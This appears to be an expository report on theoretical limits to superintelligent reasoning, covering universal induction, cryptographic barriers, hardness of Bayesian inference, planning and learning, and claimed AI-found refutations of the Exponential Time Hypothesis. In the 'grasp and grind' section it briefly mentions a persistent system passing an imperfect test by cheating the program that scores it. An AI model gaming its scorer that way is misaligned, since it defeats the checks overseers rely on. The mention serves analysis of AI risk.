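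A 1,000-bit program is only as long as about 125 characters of text, but Levin search could need about 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10³⁰¹, steps to find it. A computer performing 10¹⁸ steps a second since the Big Bang would have completed about 4 × 10³⁵. In that many steps, Levin search would be guaranteed to find only programs of up to about 118 bits, even if each program finished in a single step.

The factor 2^l depends on the program, not the size of the input, so theorists ignore it when they compare growth rates. Anyone can write down Levin search today, and if P equals NP, it finds solutions to satisfiable logical formulas in polynomial time. But it would still be useless unless the fast program it has to find were extremely short.

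Hutter notes that researchers have applied Levin search successfully "when handled with care". The search runs much faster if the programming language already contains the right building blocks. If they leave only 20 bits to find, the slowdown is a factor of about a million, which is practical for many tasks. But then much of the work is finding the building blocks.

Hutter's own "fastest" algorithm replaces the huge factor with a huge constant. It runs three processes at once. One lists all possible proofs and collects programs that provably solve the problem within a provable time. Another calculates those time limits for the input at hand. The last, with 80% of the computing time, runs whichever program currently has the lowest limit. If p is any program with such a proof, and t_p(x) is its time limit on input x, the algorithm takes at most

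5 · t_p(x) + d_p · (time to calculate t_p(x)) + c_p

steps. The constants d_p and c_p do not depend on x, so on large enough inputs the algorithm is usually at most about five times slower than the best provable method. But c_p grows exponentially with the length of the proof. For a proof of 10,000 bits, or 1,250 characters, it exceeds 10³⁰¹⁰ steps. Hutter presented the result partly as a warning about notation that hides constants. He also observed that the theorem doesn't help with poorly specified problems, and a goal such as winning an election has no formal specification to prove anything about.

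### What would make universal inference efficient

All these methods search blindly through programs. A reasoner could avoid this if some efficient algorithm found short programs directly. According to *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2025), Solomonoff suggested the necessary change to the problem, which is to consider only programs that print the data within some time limit t.

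With the time limit, the question "Does a program of at most s bits print this string within t steps?" belongs to NP, because anyone can check a proposed program by running it. If P equals NP, a polynomial-time algorithm can answer the question. It can also find the program one bit at a time, starting by checking whether one exists that begins with 0. Given a table of planetary positions, a reasoner using this algorithm might return something like Kepler's laws and a list of measurement errors.

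In 1995, the complexity theorist Russell Impagliazzo described five possible worlds, and he called the one in which P equals NP "Algorithmica". A reasoner in Algorithmica would be powerful in practice only if the polynomial bounding the time needed to solve NP problems were also small. Even then, the shortest explanation of the data might be false, and choosing actions over a long future could remain hard, because planning problems can be harder than NP.

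Efficient universal inference is possible under a much weaker assumption than P = NP. Hirahara and Nanashima (2025) assume only that a randomised polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the length of the shortest time-limited program. They then construct an algorithm that predicts the output of any unknown randomised program, at almost every point in the sequence, in time polynomial in that program's running time. The assumption holds if problems in NP are easy on typical inputs, even if their worst cases are intractable.

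Hirahara and Nanashima also prove a result that needs no assumption. They give an explicit polynomial-time family of predictors and show that if any efficient method can predict the next bits of a source to a given constant accuracy, some member of the family can too. Like Levin search, this result shows that a best general method can exist without being useful, and they concede that theirs may be too slow in practice.

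### What cryptography rules out

A good cipher shows the difference between an efficient reasoner and an ideal one. Suppose a short program expands a secret 256-bit key into a long stream of bits that no efficient test can tell from coin flips. After seeing a modest amount of the stream, Solomonoff induction would predict the rest almost perfectly, because the program and key together are a short explanation of it. An efficient predictor would do no better than guessing, since trying every key would take about 10⁷⁷ attempts.

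If one-way functions exist, so do such streams. Impagliazzo and Levin stated the connection in both directions in 1990, and *Non-Trivial Zero-Knowledge Implies One-Way Functions* (2026) gives a modern version. It concerns efficient programs that turn an input and some hidden random bits into an output. Universal extrapolation is possible if, for every such program, an efficient algorithm can take the input and output and produce hidden bits that could have led to that output, with almost the same probabilities as the real ones. Running the program from those bits then shows what might come next. Universal extrapolation is possible if and only if one-way functions do not exist. In this version, the algorithm has to work only for infinitely many input lengths, may use extra information prepared for each length, and may have any error that shrinks polynomially.

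Impagliazzo and Levin gave few details and omitted the proof of a related claim about estimating a string's probability under a time-limited version of Solomonoff's weighting. In 2023, Hirahara and Nanashima supplied what they call the first written proof and used it to build learning algorithms. Their main theorem concerns efficient sources that start in a hidden state, chosen by an efficient random process, and may change state as they run. An efficient learner that can handle every such source without knowing how it works exists if and only if there are no one-way functions. Here, a function counts as one-way if it is hard to invert at infinitely many input lengths.

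If a moment is chosen at random from roughly the first s/(ε²δ) observations, where s is the size of the state in bits, the learner's prediction at that moment is within ε of the true probabilities with probability 1 − δ. For a 1,000-bit state, with ε and δ both 10%, that is a million observations, multiplied by a constant that the theorem does not specify.

Hirahara and Nanashima named their paper after Pessiland, the bleakest of Impagliazzo's five worlds, where typical problems in NP are hard but no one-way functions exist. Their theorem shows that Pessiland would be what they call "a wonderland for machine learning". In the table, an "efficient source" is a program that generates data in polynomial time.

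| World | Problems in NP | One-way functions | Efficient universal inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | all easy | none | for every efficient source |
| Heuristica | easy on typical inputs, hard in the worst case | none | for every efficient source |
| Pessiland | hard on typical inputs | none | for typical efficient sources |
| Minicrypt | hard on typical inputs | exist, but public-key encryption does not | impossible |
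| Cryptomania | hard on typical inputs | exist, and so does public-key encryption | impossible |

Nobody knows which world we live in, but most cryptographers work as if it were one of the last two. If that assumption is right, no efficient machine can infer optimally from all efficiently generated data. Collecting more data would not help much. *Universal Inductive Inference of Quantum States* (2026) notes that one-way functions rule out a universal learner, even if it gets polynomially many observations and may make errors at a constant rate.

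*Quantum Pessiland* (2026) explains that some quantum cryptography might survive without one-way functions. Inference from quantum data may therefore stay hard without them too. *Universal Inductive Inference of Quantum States* proves that this inference is hard if "one-way puzzles" exist. A quantum computer can generate these puzzles together with their answers but cannot solve them efficiently.

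These theorems apply to a learner that must handle every efficient source, including ciphers designed to be unpredictable. They don't show that any particular natural source, such as the weather or a person's habits, is hard to learn. Goldberg and colleagues expect more restricted learning tasks to be more likely to have efficient algorithms. There is also some evidence that the data people collect are far from cipher-like. Blier and Ollivier, cited in Hirahara and Nanashima's 2025 paper, found experimentally that deep learning models compress their training data very well, even after counting their enormous number of parameters.

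Even for the universal distribution itself, cryptography is an obstacle to only some operations. *Learning with Simulators* (2026) notes that computing the probability of a given string is, roughly speaking, feasible only if one-way functions do not exist. Drawing a random string from the time-limited distribution is easy, because it only requires running a random program. The paper's learning method needs approximate samples and does not compute the probabilities.

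### Whether threat models need an ideal reasoner

Genewein and colleagues, who include both Hutter and Legg, put AIXI at the far end of a scale that real systems can only approach from below. They set the bar for superintelligence by comparison with people. The system has to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and do the work perhaps ten times faster. The theorems about one-way functions would be a serious objection to a threat model (an account of how a system could cause harm and what abilities that would require) that relied on a machine able to infer everything from any data, but this account of superintelligence does not rely on such a machine.

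A system could meet that standard without being able to predict the output of a good cipher, because the experts couldn't predict it either. It also wouldn't need AIXI's breadth. Genewein and colleagues say that a specialised method, such as a large neural network, may beat AIXI on a particular set of tests, and that AIXI is certain to win only as the tests cover more and more of all computable tasks.

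AIXI has some influence on the forecast by Genewein and colleagues. Training a large model to predict text can be seen as a crude approximation to Solomonoff's method, and adding planning resembles the step from Solomonoff to AIXI. They think this suggests that current methods might reach superintelligence without meeting a fundamental theoretical barrier, though they call the arguments "neither complete nor conclusive". Their caution is justified, because knowing that an approximation improves with more computation doesn't tell us how much more it needs. They also note that brute-force approximations of AIXI need very rapidly growing resources for steady gains.

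In some stories about superintelligence, a machine works out the laws of physics from a few frames of video. To do this, it would have to use data almost as efficiently as Solomonoff induction. The frames may contain enough information to favour the right laws, but the machine would still have to find those laws among all the alternatives in the time available.

### Grasp and grind

The intelligence score that AIXI maximises leaves out how much an agent computes. In *From Grind to Grasp* (2026), Google DeepMind researcher Peter Sunehag proposes a vocabulary that includes it. He defines a system's grasp of a task as the levels of performance it can reach with each amount of work, given a fixed amount of outside information. A system with better grasp needs less work to get the same result, though one with poor grasp may still succeed by doing a lot of work, which he calls grind.

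How much information a program is given matters because a hint can replace computation. In Sunehag's example, a program searches for the one correct string of n bits by testing candidates in order. If the correct string is the last candidate, a hint giving its first λ bits leaves 2^(n−λ) tests. For a 1,000-bit string, a 980-bit hint cuts the search from about 10³⁰¹ tests to about a million. Anyone comparing two systems therefore has to give both the same hints.

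Learning a rule can replace a long computation with a short one. Another of Sunehag's examples is a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1. At every step, each cell adds its right-hand neighbour's value to its own and keeps the remainder after division by two. Finding one cell's value after 1,024 steps by direct simulation takes 524,800 updates. But when the number of steps is a power of two, the contributions from the cells in between cancel, and the answer depends only on the starting values of the cell itself and the cell that many places to its right. A program that stores this rule only has to read along the row once and do one addition. Discovering the rule takes separate work, which later users of the program don't have to repeat.

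Grasp also affects how many attempts a system needs if it answers partly at random, as language models do. Suppose one model succeeds on 10% of its attempts and another on 40%, attempts are independent, and a test can recognise success. The weaker model needs 22 attempts to have at least a 90% chance of succeeding, and the stronger one needs 5. If computing gets five times cheaper, the weaker model can then match what the stronger one achieves at today's prices.

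Relentless effort is therefore enough for some dangerous tasks, if the attacker can make enough attempts and failures don't hinder the attack. Sunehag adds that such effort can itself be a hazard. A system that keeps trying an impossible task can succeed only by passing an imperfect test of it, for example by cheating the program that scores it.

This vocabulary fits the question of danger better than AIXI does because it describes what a system can achieve within a budget, but the answer is still hard to find. One successful run shows that the system needs at most that much work for the task. Proving that it needs at least that much requires ruling out every way the same system could succeed with less work, using the permitted information. Even such a proof would cover only that system as it stood, since a different method, or the same system after more training, might need far less.

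## Theorems on the hardest cases of inference, planning and learning

AIXI is an extreme case, but much more modest kinds of reasoning also become intractable if one method must work on every possible input. Since the 1980s, theorists have proved this for inference from evidence, planning with incomplete information and learning from examples. Each theorem applies to a particular set of inputs and a particular standard for the answer, and its relevance to a superintelligence depends heavily on both.

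### Drawing conclusions from evidence

A Bayesian network is a diagram of how uncertain things depend on one another. Each node stands for a variable, such as "the patient has flu" or "the patient has a fever", and arrows run to it from its parents, the variables that influence it directly. Each node also has a table that gives the probability of each of the variable's values for every combination of its parents' values. Inference means calculating the probability that one variable has a particular value when the values of some others are known, such as the probability of flu in a patient with a fever and no cough.

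In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that exact inference is NP-hard, by turning any 3-SAT formula into a network. *Limits of Preprocessing* (2011) outlines his construction. Each variable in the formula becomes an input node, which we can give an equal chance of being true or false. Each clause becomes a node whose parents are the variables in that clause, and its table makes it true exactly when they satisfy the clause. A chain of further nodes combines the clauses. Each node in it is true only if the previous one and the next clause are both true, so the last node is true only if the whole formula is.

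In the formula "(A or not-B or C) and (not-A or B or C)", one of the eight ways to set A, B and C makes the first clause false, and a different one makes the second false. The other six satisfy the formula, so the last node is true with probability 6/8. With n variables, the probability is the number of solutions divided by 2ⁿ, which is above zero exactly when the formula has a solution.

A 3-SAT formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses can be written as a Bayesian network of about 900 nodes, each with a table of at most eight rows. The network is easy to write down. If the formula has only one solution, a random assignment satisfies it with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and exact inference has to distinguish that from zero. A polynomial-time method that worked for every network would therefore solve 3-SAT in polynomial time. It would also count the solutions, which theorists believe is much harder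 than finding one.

### Whether an approximate answer is easier

Approximation is easy when there is no evidence. A computer can simulate the network by following the arrows and choosing each variable's value at random according to its table. After 10,000 runs, the share in which a variable came out true is within one percentage point of the correct probability about 95% of the time, however large the network. When there is evidence, the computer has to discard every run that doesn't match it, so hardly any runs are left if the evidence is improbable.

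Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that, under the usual conjectures, no other method can avoid this difficulty in every network. Huggins explains in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* (2013) that approximating a conditional probability is NP-hard whether the permitted error is a fixed amount or a fixed ratio. Randomised algorithms don't help unless they can solve every problem in NP in polynomial time.

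The case of a fixed ratio follows from Cooper's construction, because an estimate within a factor of two of zero must itself be zero. For a fixed amount, suppose a method's estimates are always within 40 percentage points of the truth. We give it the network for a formula, tell it that the last node is true, and ask for the probability that A is true. If the estimate is at least 50%, the real probability is at least 10%, so some solution has A true. If the estimate is below 50%, the real probability is below 90%, so some solution has A false. Either way, we add that value of A to the evidence and ask about B. After one question per variable we have a complete assignment, which is quick to check, so even a method this inaccurate would solve 3-SAT.

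The result matters to cognitive scientists who model the mind as a Bayesian reasoner. When critics object that the calculations are intractable, these scientists often reply that the brain approximates them. Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij argue in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* that this reply is not enough. Their example is the problem of finding the most probable explanation, which is the combination of true and false hypotheses that is most probable given some observations. This problem is NP-hard, and so is finding a combination that is nearly as probable. Even finding one whose probability is at least q is NP-hard, for any fixed q between 0 and 1.

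Kwisthout and colleagues accept that approximate methods often run fast and perform well, but argue that they do so only on inputs for which the calculation is tractable. A modeller who wants to show that a mind could do the calculation therefore has to identify what makes the mind's inputs easy. Anyone who answers the hardness argument by saying that an AI can approximate has to do the same for the AI's inputs.

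### What makes a network easy

A table of the probabilities of every combination of fifty yes-or-no variables would need 2⁵⁰ entries, or about 10¹⁵. But if the variables form a chain in which each depends only on the one before, a program can find the probability of the last without that table. It starts with the probability of the first variable, uses a table of how the second depends on the first to calculate the probability of the second, and then discards the first. Repeating this along the chain gives the probability of the last variable after 49 small steps.

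Treewidth measures how far a network is from such an easy case. To find it, we link every variable to its parents, link those parents to each other, and ignore the directions of the arrows. We then put the variables into overlapping groups so that every linked pair shares a group. The groups must form a tree, and the groups that contain any given variable must be connected within it. We choose the groups so that the largest is as small as possible, and the treewidth is the size of that largest group minus one. A chain has treewidth 1.

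Inference can then go through the tree one group at a time, using a table for each group instead of one enormous table. If the treewidth is 5, each group has at most six variables, so each table needs at most 2⁶ = 64 entries. Fifty variables need at most 50 groups, so the tables have at most 3,200 entries in total.

| Treewidth | Entries for 50 variables | Entries for 500 variables |
|---|---|---|
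| 1 | 200 | 2,000 |
| 5 | 3,200 | 32,000 |
| 20 | 105 million | 1 billion |
| One table for everything | 10¹⁵ | 3 × 10¹⁵⁰ |

Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag write in *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks* that the time needed for inference also grows linearly with the size of the network and exponentially only with its treewidth. As a rule of thumb, engineers who build these networks give each variable only a few parents to keep the treewidth low.

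The paper's own theorem is that no algorithm can do inference in polynomial time on arbitrary networks of large treewidth, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). ETH is the conjecture that 3-SAT with n variables needs time 2^(cn) for some constant c above 0. A specialised algorithm might still run in polynomial time on a particular class of these networks by exploiting some other property.

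OpenAI and Anthropic claim to have refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). According to Enter.co's article *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, OpenAI's algorithm would count the solutions of formulas like those in 3-SAT in subexponential time. If the proof holds up, the theorem about large treewidth rests on a false assumption. Inference would still be NP-hard, because subexponential time can be far longer than polynomial time, and inference in networks with small treewidth would be as easy as before.

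Limiting a network to a few variables is not enough to make inference efficient if each variable can take many values. *Parameterized Complexity Results for Bayesian Inference* (2022) shows this with a problem that amounts to finding k people in a crowd who all know each other. For ten people in a crowd of 1,000, the network needs only 56 variables: ten with 1,000 possible values each, 45 to check every pair, and one to combine the checks. But there are 10³⁰ ways to assign values to the first ten. For problems of this kind, theorists expect the exponent in the running time to keep rising with the number of variables.

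Randomness in the network can make inference much easier. Cooper's construction needs nodes that follow from their parents with certainty, and Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference*, note that the hardness of approximation applies to networks that may contain probabilities arbitrarily close to 0. If no table contains such extremes, their randomised algorithm can approximate the answer in polynomial time, at least when there are only a few observations. The condition limits how much a variable's parents can change its probabilities. For example, it allows a symptom whose probability varies by a factor of three, from 10% to 30%, depending on its causes. Huggins concludes that determinism is the main obstacle. This is moderately good news for a system that reasons about illnesses or markets, where most causes only shift the odds, but less so for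 one that reasons about software or locks.

### Planning without seeing everything

An agent that can always see the state of the world can plan in time polynomial in the number of states, even if its actions have random results. It works backwards from the last step and finds the best action for each state. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that planning becomes PSPACE-hard if the agent gets only partial information about the state. Their theorem is about solving every such problem exactly, with the number of steps no larger than the number of states.

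Planning is harder here because the best action can depend on everything the agent has observed so far. With two possible observations at each step, there are 2⁵⁰ possible histories after 50 steps, and a complete plan has to cover them all. A burglar in a dark house faces this kind of problem, as does a doctor who orders tests before choosing a treatment.

Without a limit on the number of steps, the problem is not computable. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved around 2000 that no algorithm can determine, for every problem of this kind, whether some plan reaches the goal with more than a given probability. No algorithm can always approximate the best achievable probability either.

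That result depends on an unlimited future. If a reward loses 5% of its value with each step of delay, everything after step 200 is worth less than one part in 25,000 of the total. An agent can ignore those later steps and still get very close to the best possible result, so an approximate answer is computable, though it may take an enormous amount of computation. An agent with a particular plan also doesn't have to know whether a better one exists. If it has a good model of the situation, it can estimate the plan's chance of success by simulation and go ahead if the chance is high enough.

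### Learning from examples

In 1988 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest showed that training can be NP-hard even for a neural network with three nodes. Two of the nodes each multiply the inputs by adjustable weights, add up the results, and output 1 if the total passes a threshold. The third does the same with their outputs. Deciding whether some choice of weights and thresholds gives the right answer for every example in a training set is NP-complete.

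The three-node theorem applies only to finding a perfect fit with a network of exactly that shape. Blum and Rivest also described a case in which switching to a more powerful representation makes training easier. Engineers today routinely train networks with far more weights than a minimal solution would need, so for them the theorem is mainly a reason not to insist on the smallest network.

Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant proved in 1989 that, if certain ciphers are secure, no efficient algorithm can learn every rule in some quite simple classes, including short logical formulas and shallow neural networks. This holds even if the learner can express what it has learned as any efficient program and only needs to predict slightly better than a coin flip.

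Roughly, each example in the proof is an encrypted number, and its label is the last bit of the original number. The cipher has a public key for encrypting and a secret key for decrypting. Anyone with the public key can produce labelled examples by encrypting numbers of their choice, so the examples give a learner nothing that an attacker couldn't make alone. A learner that could predict the labels of new encrypted numbers would therefore break the cipher. The labelling rule is still simple for anyone with the secret key. As with universal inference, the data that no efficient learner can predict come from a cipher designed to be unpredictable.

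The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert developed in the 1990s, also seems to rule out general learning, though it does not concern running time. Under the theorem, all learning methods do equally well on unseen cases when averaged over every possible rule. For example, there are 256 possible rules that assign yes or no to each of the eight three-bit strings. After a learner has seen the right answers for six strings, four rules still fit, one for each way of answering the remaining two. For either string, two of these rules give yes and two give no, so whatever the learner predicts will be right half the time on average, the same as a method that always answers yes.

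Averaging in this way treats all 256 rules as equally likely, which is the same as deciding every answer by a coin flip. In such a world the past would be no guide to the future, and human brains could learn no better than machines. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that a good model exists for any particular computable function. Practical learning methods have an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some rules over others, and they succeed where the preference suits the data. For example, convolutional neural networks look for the same small patterns all over a picture, which works well because an edge or an eye can appear anywhere. Solomonoff's preference for short programs is also an inductive bias. Guerzhoy says it is a contingent fact about the universe that learning works at all, so someone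 who thinks a certain kind of learning is impossible needs evidence about our universe.

### Learning to behave like a person

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), the cognitive scientists van Rooij, Guest and colleagues make the most ambitious recent use of a hardness theorem against AI. They claim to have formally proved that creating a system with human-like or human-level cognition is intractable, and they infer that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy".

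The proof is about a fictional engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect as many error-free examples as she likes of situations and the ways a person might behave in them. She can use any learning method, present or future. Her task is to find a program, within some size limit, that does slightly better than chance at choosing a behaviour a human might show. She needs only a non-negligible chance of finding one. Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning, and according to their "Ingenia Theorem", no tractable method can solve it.

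The theorem's proof uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. A source produces strings of bits, each with a yes-or-no label. We know in advance that either an efficient program of at most a certain size predicts every label, or no program of that size does noticeably better than a coin flip. Hirahara proved in 2022 that determining which is true is intractable. If Dr. Ingenia had a tractable method, we could determine this by running it on the source several times, testing the resulting programs on fresh examples, and answering "perfect" if one of them beat chance. Since no tractable method can determine this, hers can't exist.

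Van Rooij and colleagues argue from this that AI systems, however good they become, will behave differently from humans in exponentially many situations, and that careful tests will expose the difference. They extend the argument to individual abilities such as language, reasoning and perception. They also argue that nobody can call human-level AI inevitable without a tractable way to build it.

Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, thinks the proof fails because it uses two different meanings of "the data". Dr. Ingenia's method has to learn from human behaviour, but the proof applies it to the sources in Perfect-vs-Chance, which may be nothing like human behaviour. A method could learn human behaviour well and fail on those sources without any contradiction. The appendix to the original paper requires a method that can learn from any source. With that requirement the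 proof can be valid, but it shows only that some efficient rules cannot be learned efficiently, which theorists had known since Valiant's work in 1984.

To show that the argument must contain a mistake, Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with another task. Nothing in the mathematics is specific to people, so the same argument would "prove" that no tractable method can learn to tell whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale, which a program can learn very easily. He compares the mistake to declaring a particular logical formula intractable because SAT is NP-complete. A polynomial-time algorithm can solve the formula if every clause has only two literals.

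His objection is convincing, and it resembles an argument that van Rooij herself made with Kwisthout and Wareham. They explained the success of approximate methods by a mismatch between the general problem, which is intractable, and the inputs a method receives in practice. The Ingenia Theorem covers the general problem of learning from any efficient source, but it doesn't show that human behaviour is among the hard cases.

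The theorem could be defended on the grounds that it covers only sources a computer can sample from efficiently. Guerzhoy answers that this still includes many sources that no human resembles, such as the output of a cryptographic function. Human behaviour is much more structured. Someone playing chess follows the rules, and the scenes people see have the regularities of natural images. The theorem also gives no lower bound on the difficulty of the engineer's real task. Van Rooij and colleagues claim that the real task must be at least as hard as theirs, because their ideal conditions make the work easier, but their task is much harder in one respect, since the method has to work for every source.

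A better defence would be to find a part of human behaviour that is unlearnable. People can encrypt messages with pen and paper, for example, so data about people could include encrypted text. Guerzhoy replies that learning may become easier if the data include the intermediate steps people write down. If the data leave out both the steps and the secret key, nobody can learn to predict the result, but that isn't an interesting failure. If the data include computer code for the procedures people follow, a system could use the code. He doesn't claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable, and he agrees that nobody has proved human-level AI is inevitable.

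The theorem's low standard of success is another problem for the conclusions about existing systems. Almost every random string of letters is nonsense, so a language model does far better than chance if it gives a sensible reply to even one ordinary question in a hundred, which today's models easily manage. Intractability is a claim about growing inputs, so van Rooij and colleagues might answer that performance will collapse as situations become more complex. But the theorem doesn't specify where a collapse would begin, and the situations people deal with have a limited size.

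Even a repaired version of the theorem would limit only how well a machine can learn to behave like a person. The strongest chess programs often choose moves that no human player would, and still win. A system that learns to write code by trial and error, using a program that checks whether the code works, doesn't have to match human behaviour either. If such a system became dangerous, being a poor imitation of a human would not make it safer.

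## How firm the conjectures behind the limits are

Nearly all the limits described so far depend on a conjecture. The NP-hardness results, for example, rule out polynomial-time algorithms only if P differs from NP. Other theorems need stronger assumptions about how long 3-SAT takes or how secure ciphers are, and some of these assumptions are much firmer than others. One of the most widely used is the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which OpenAI and Anthropic claim to have refuted.

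### The assumptions in order of strength

The weakest assumption in common use is P ≠ NP. It rules out polynomial-time algorithms for 3-SAT, but not slower ones. If some algorithm solved 3-SAT in 2^√n steps, P could still differ from NP, yet a formula with 1,000 variables would take only about three billion steps. PPSZ, the best of the methods compared earlier, would need around 10¹¹⁶ runs. Concluding that large formulas are out of reach therefore requires a stronger assumption.

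| Assumption | What it rules out | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| P ≠ NP | 3-SAT in polynomial time | open, and almost all researchers believe it |
| Satisfiability Hypothesis (1990) | 3-SAT in 2^(n^0.99) steps, or with any other fixed power of n below 1 | open |
| ETH (1999) | 3-SAT in 2^(cn) steps for every c above 0, however small | false, if the claimed proofs are right |
| Strong ETH | a single base below 2 that works for every clause length | falls with ETH |
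| One-way functions exist | a fast way to invert every easily computed function on typical inputs | open, and most cryptography depends on it |

Strong ETH implies ETH, which implies the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which implies P ≠ NP. The existence of one-way functions also implies P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved that it implies ETH or that ETH implies it.

The evidence for these assumptions is mostly that people have looked for faster algorithms and failed to find them. Lecture notes from MIT CSAIL present the best SAT algorithms as the key reason people believe ETH and Strong ETH. Ryan Williams of MIT spent years trying to refute Strong ETH, he said in an interview quoted in Mediafax's *OpenAI anunță o descoperire surprinzătoare*. His attempts failed badly, but they gave him ideas for solving other problems. He still didn't believe the hypothesis, because related problems had turned out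 to have faster algorithms and he saw no good reason for SAT to be different.

Jack Edmonds, who worked on early versions of these classes in the 1960s, cared less about proof than about how quickly anyone can solve problems in the real world. In *NP-complete Problems and Physics*, Aaronson recalls Edmonds interrupting a talk to say that P ≠ NP holds in practice for now but "might become false in the future."

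Recent work may have strengthened the case for P ≠ NP. OpenAI and Anthropic published separate proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a counterpart of P ≠ NP for calculations built from additions and multiplications, on 23 November 2026, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*. Proving VP ≠ VNP would not imply P ≠ NP, and no human mathematician had checked Anthropic's proof, according to company documentation quoted in NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*. But Aaronson wrote after these results that he felt, for the first time, that a proof of P ≠ NP might not be far off.

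### What quantum computers would change

In 1994 Peter Shor found a quantum algorithm that factors whole numbers in polynomial time. Factoring reduces to finding the period of a repeating sequence, which a quantum computer can do quickly. A large enough quantum computer could therefore quickly undo the multiplication of two primes, the most familiar candidate for a one-way function. Other candidates, such as those based on lattices of points in many dimensions, have no known fast quantum attack, so building a large quantum computer wouldn't refute the conjecture that one-way functions exist.

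Factoring is unusually structured. For problems without that structure, the main quantum tool is the algorithm Lov Grover published in 1996, which finds one marked item among N in about √N steps, so an exhaustive search of 2ⁿ assignments takes about 2^(n/2) steps. At 100 variables and a generous billion quantum steps a second, the search would take 13 days instead of 40 trillion years. That is still much slower than PPSZ on an ordinary computer, which needs about 1.307ⁿ runs against Grover's 1.414ⁿ steps. A quantum computer could also apply Grover's method to the coin flips in PPSZ, cutting the runs to about 1.143ⁿ. This would double the number of variables within reach, but the growth would still be exponential.

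Theorists proved in the 1990s that a quantum algorithm that can only test candidate solutions can't beat Grover's square-root speedup. An algorithm that exploited the structure of formulas might do better, but nobody has found one that solves NP-complete problems in polynomial time, and most researchers don't expect one.

In 2008 Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that exponential quantum speed-ups need structure in general, at least if we measure time by how often an algorithm consults its input. On 6 November 2026 the company Physical Superintelligence announced a proof that its research system had found with an unreleased Anthropic model. Root.cz's *Důkaz významné matematické domněnky o kvantových počítačích nalezen s pomocí AI* reports that Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step, had verified the proof, but that it had not yet gone through independent review.

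### The claimed refutation of ETH

Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed ETH in 1999, and it became a standard starting point for proofs that problems are hard. Anthropic estimates that more than 800 papers relied on it, according to Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*. NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* reports that Daniel Lokshtanov, a computer scientist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, thought about 50 of his papers might become irrelevant or need another look.

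OpenAI published its refutation on 26 October 2026 in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*. Anthropic published its own a few hours later, with "Claude (Anthropic)" as the author. Both companies date the discovery to 16 October. Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* reports that, according to Anthropic, an internal research model found the core of the algorithm without human input.

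The two results are nearly the same. Each algorithm counts the solutions of any formula whose clauses have at most k literals, for any fixed k. Wu and Wang (2026), in *Circuit Lower Bounds for Extended Gate Bases from Subexponential Counting*, give Anthropic's theorem in full. For n variables, the number of steps is at most 2 to the power

C · k² · n · log log n / √(log n),

where C is a constant that does not depend on the formula and the logarithms are to base 2. As n grows, √(log n) grows faster than log log n, so the exponent becomes a smaller and smaller fraction of n. Eventually it falls below cn for every c above 0, which is what ETH rules out. The running time is still far above any polynomial, so the result leaves P versus NP open.

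Both papers come with proofs in Lean. A Lean check makes a logical error very unlikely, but Stefan Szeider of the Vienna University of Technology pointed out to reporters that people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the paper's claim. He expected the proof to survive. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, OpenAI's formal version covers a slightly slower running time than its paper, but one that would still refute ETH.

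Impagliazzo, Paturi and Williams are organising the independent review. Enter.co reports that the three asked OpenAI for all its raw data and warned that their participation should not be taken as certification. OpenAI agreed to publish the data and to pay for a conference on the result. On 7 November, *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026) reported that the reviewers had not reached a verdict. In early December, Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* still described the results as claims that would refute ETH.

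Several papers from October and November already treat the refutation as established and build on it, while others call it a "claimed" or "reported" result. It is probably right, since two companies reached it separately and computers have checked both proofs, but the people best placed to confirm it have not yet done so.

### How the algorithms avoid exhaustive search

Suppose we cut a formula into K parts. Each part gets its own copy of the variables it shares with other parts, and the copies have to agree. For each part, a program tabulates which combinations of values for its copies satisfy its clauses. The number of solutions is then a sum over all consistent assignments to the copies, where each term is the product of one entry from every table.

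A set of tables linked in this way is a tensor network, and contracting it means computing the sum by combining tables a few at a time. A similar method makes inference easy in Bayesian networks of small treewidth. In a tangled formula, however, the combined tables become enormous whatever order the program uses.

The new algorithms loosen the tangle by rewriting the links. In the simplest case, we write two copies of a bit as x and y, each either +1 or −1. The expression (1 + xy)/2 equals 1 if the copies agree and 0 if they don't, so it can replace the link between them. It is also the sum of 1/2 and xy/2. The first term contains neither bit, and the second is a product of x, which belongs to one part, and y, which belongs to the other, so neither term ties the two tables together.

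Cutting links one at a time gains nothing, because each cut doubles the number of terms. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, describes how Anthropic's algorithm handles a whole set of links together. The algorithm rewrites them as a signed sum of terms, each of which takes little computation to contract in its own order. It then merges groups of nodes in each term and repeats the procedure on the merged network.

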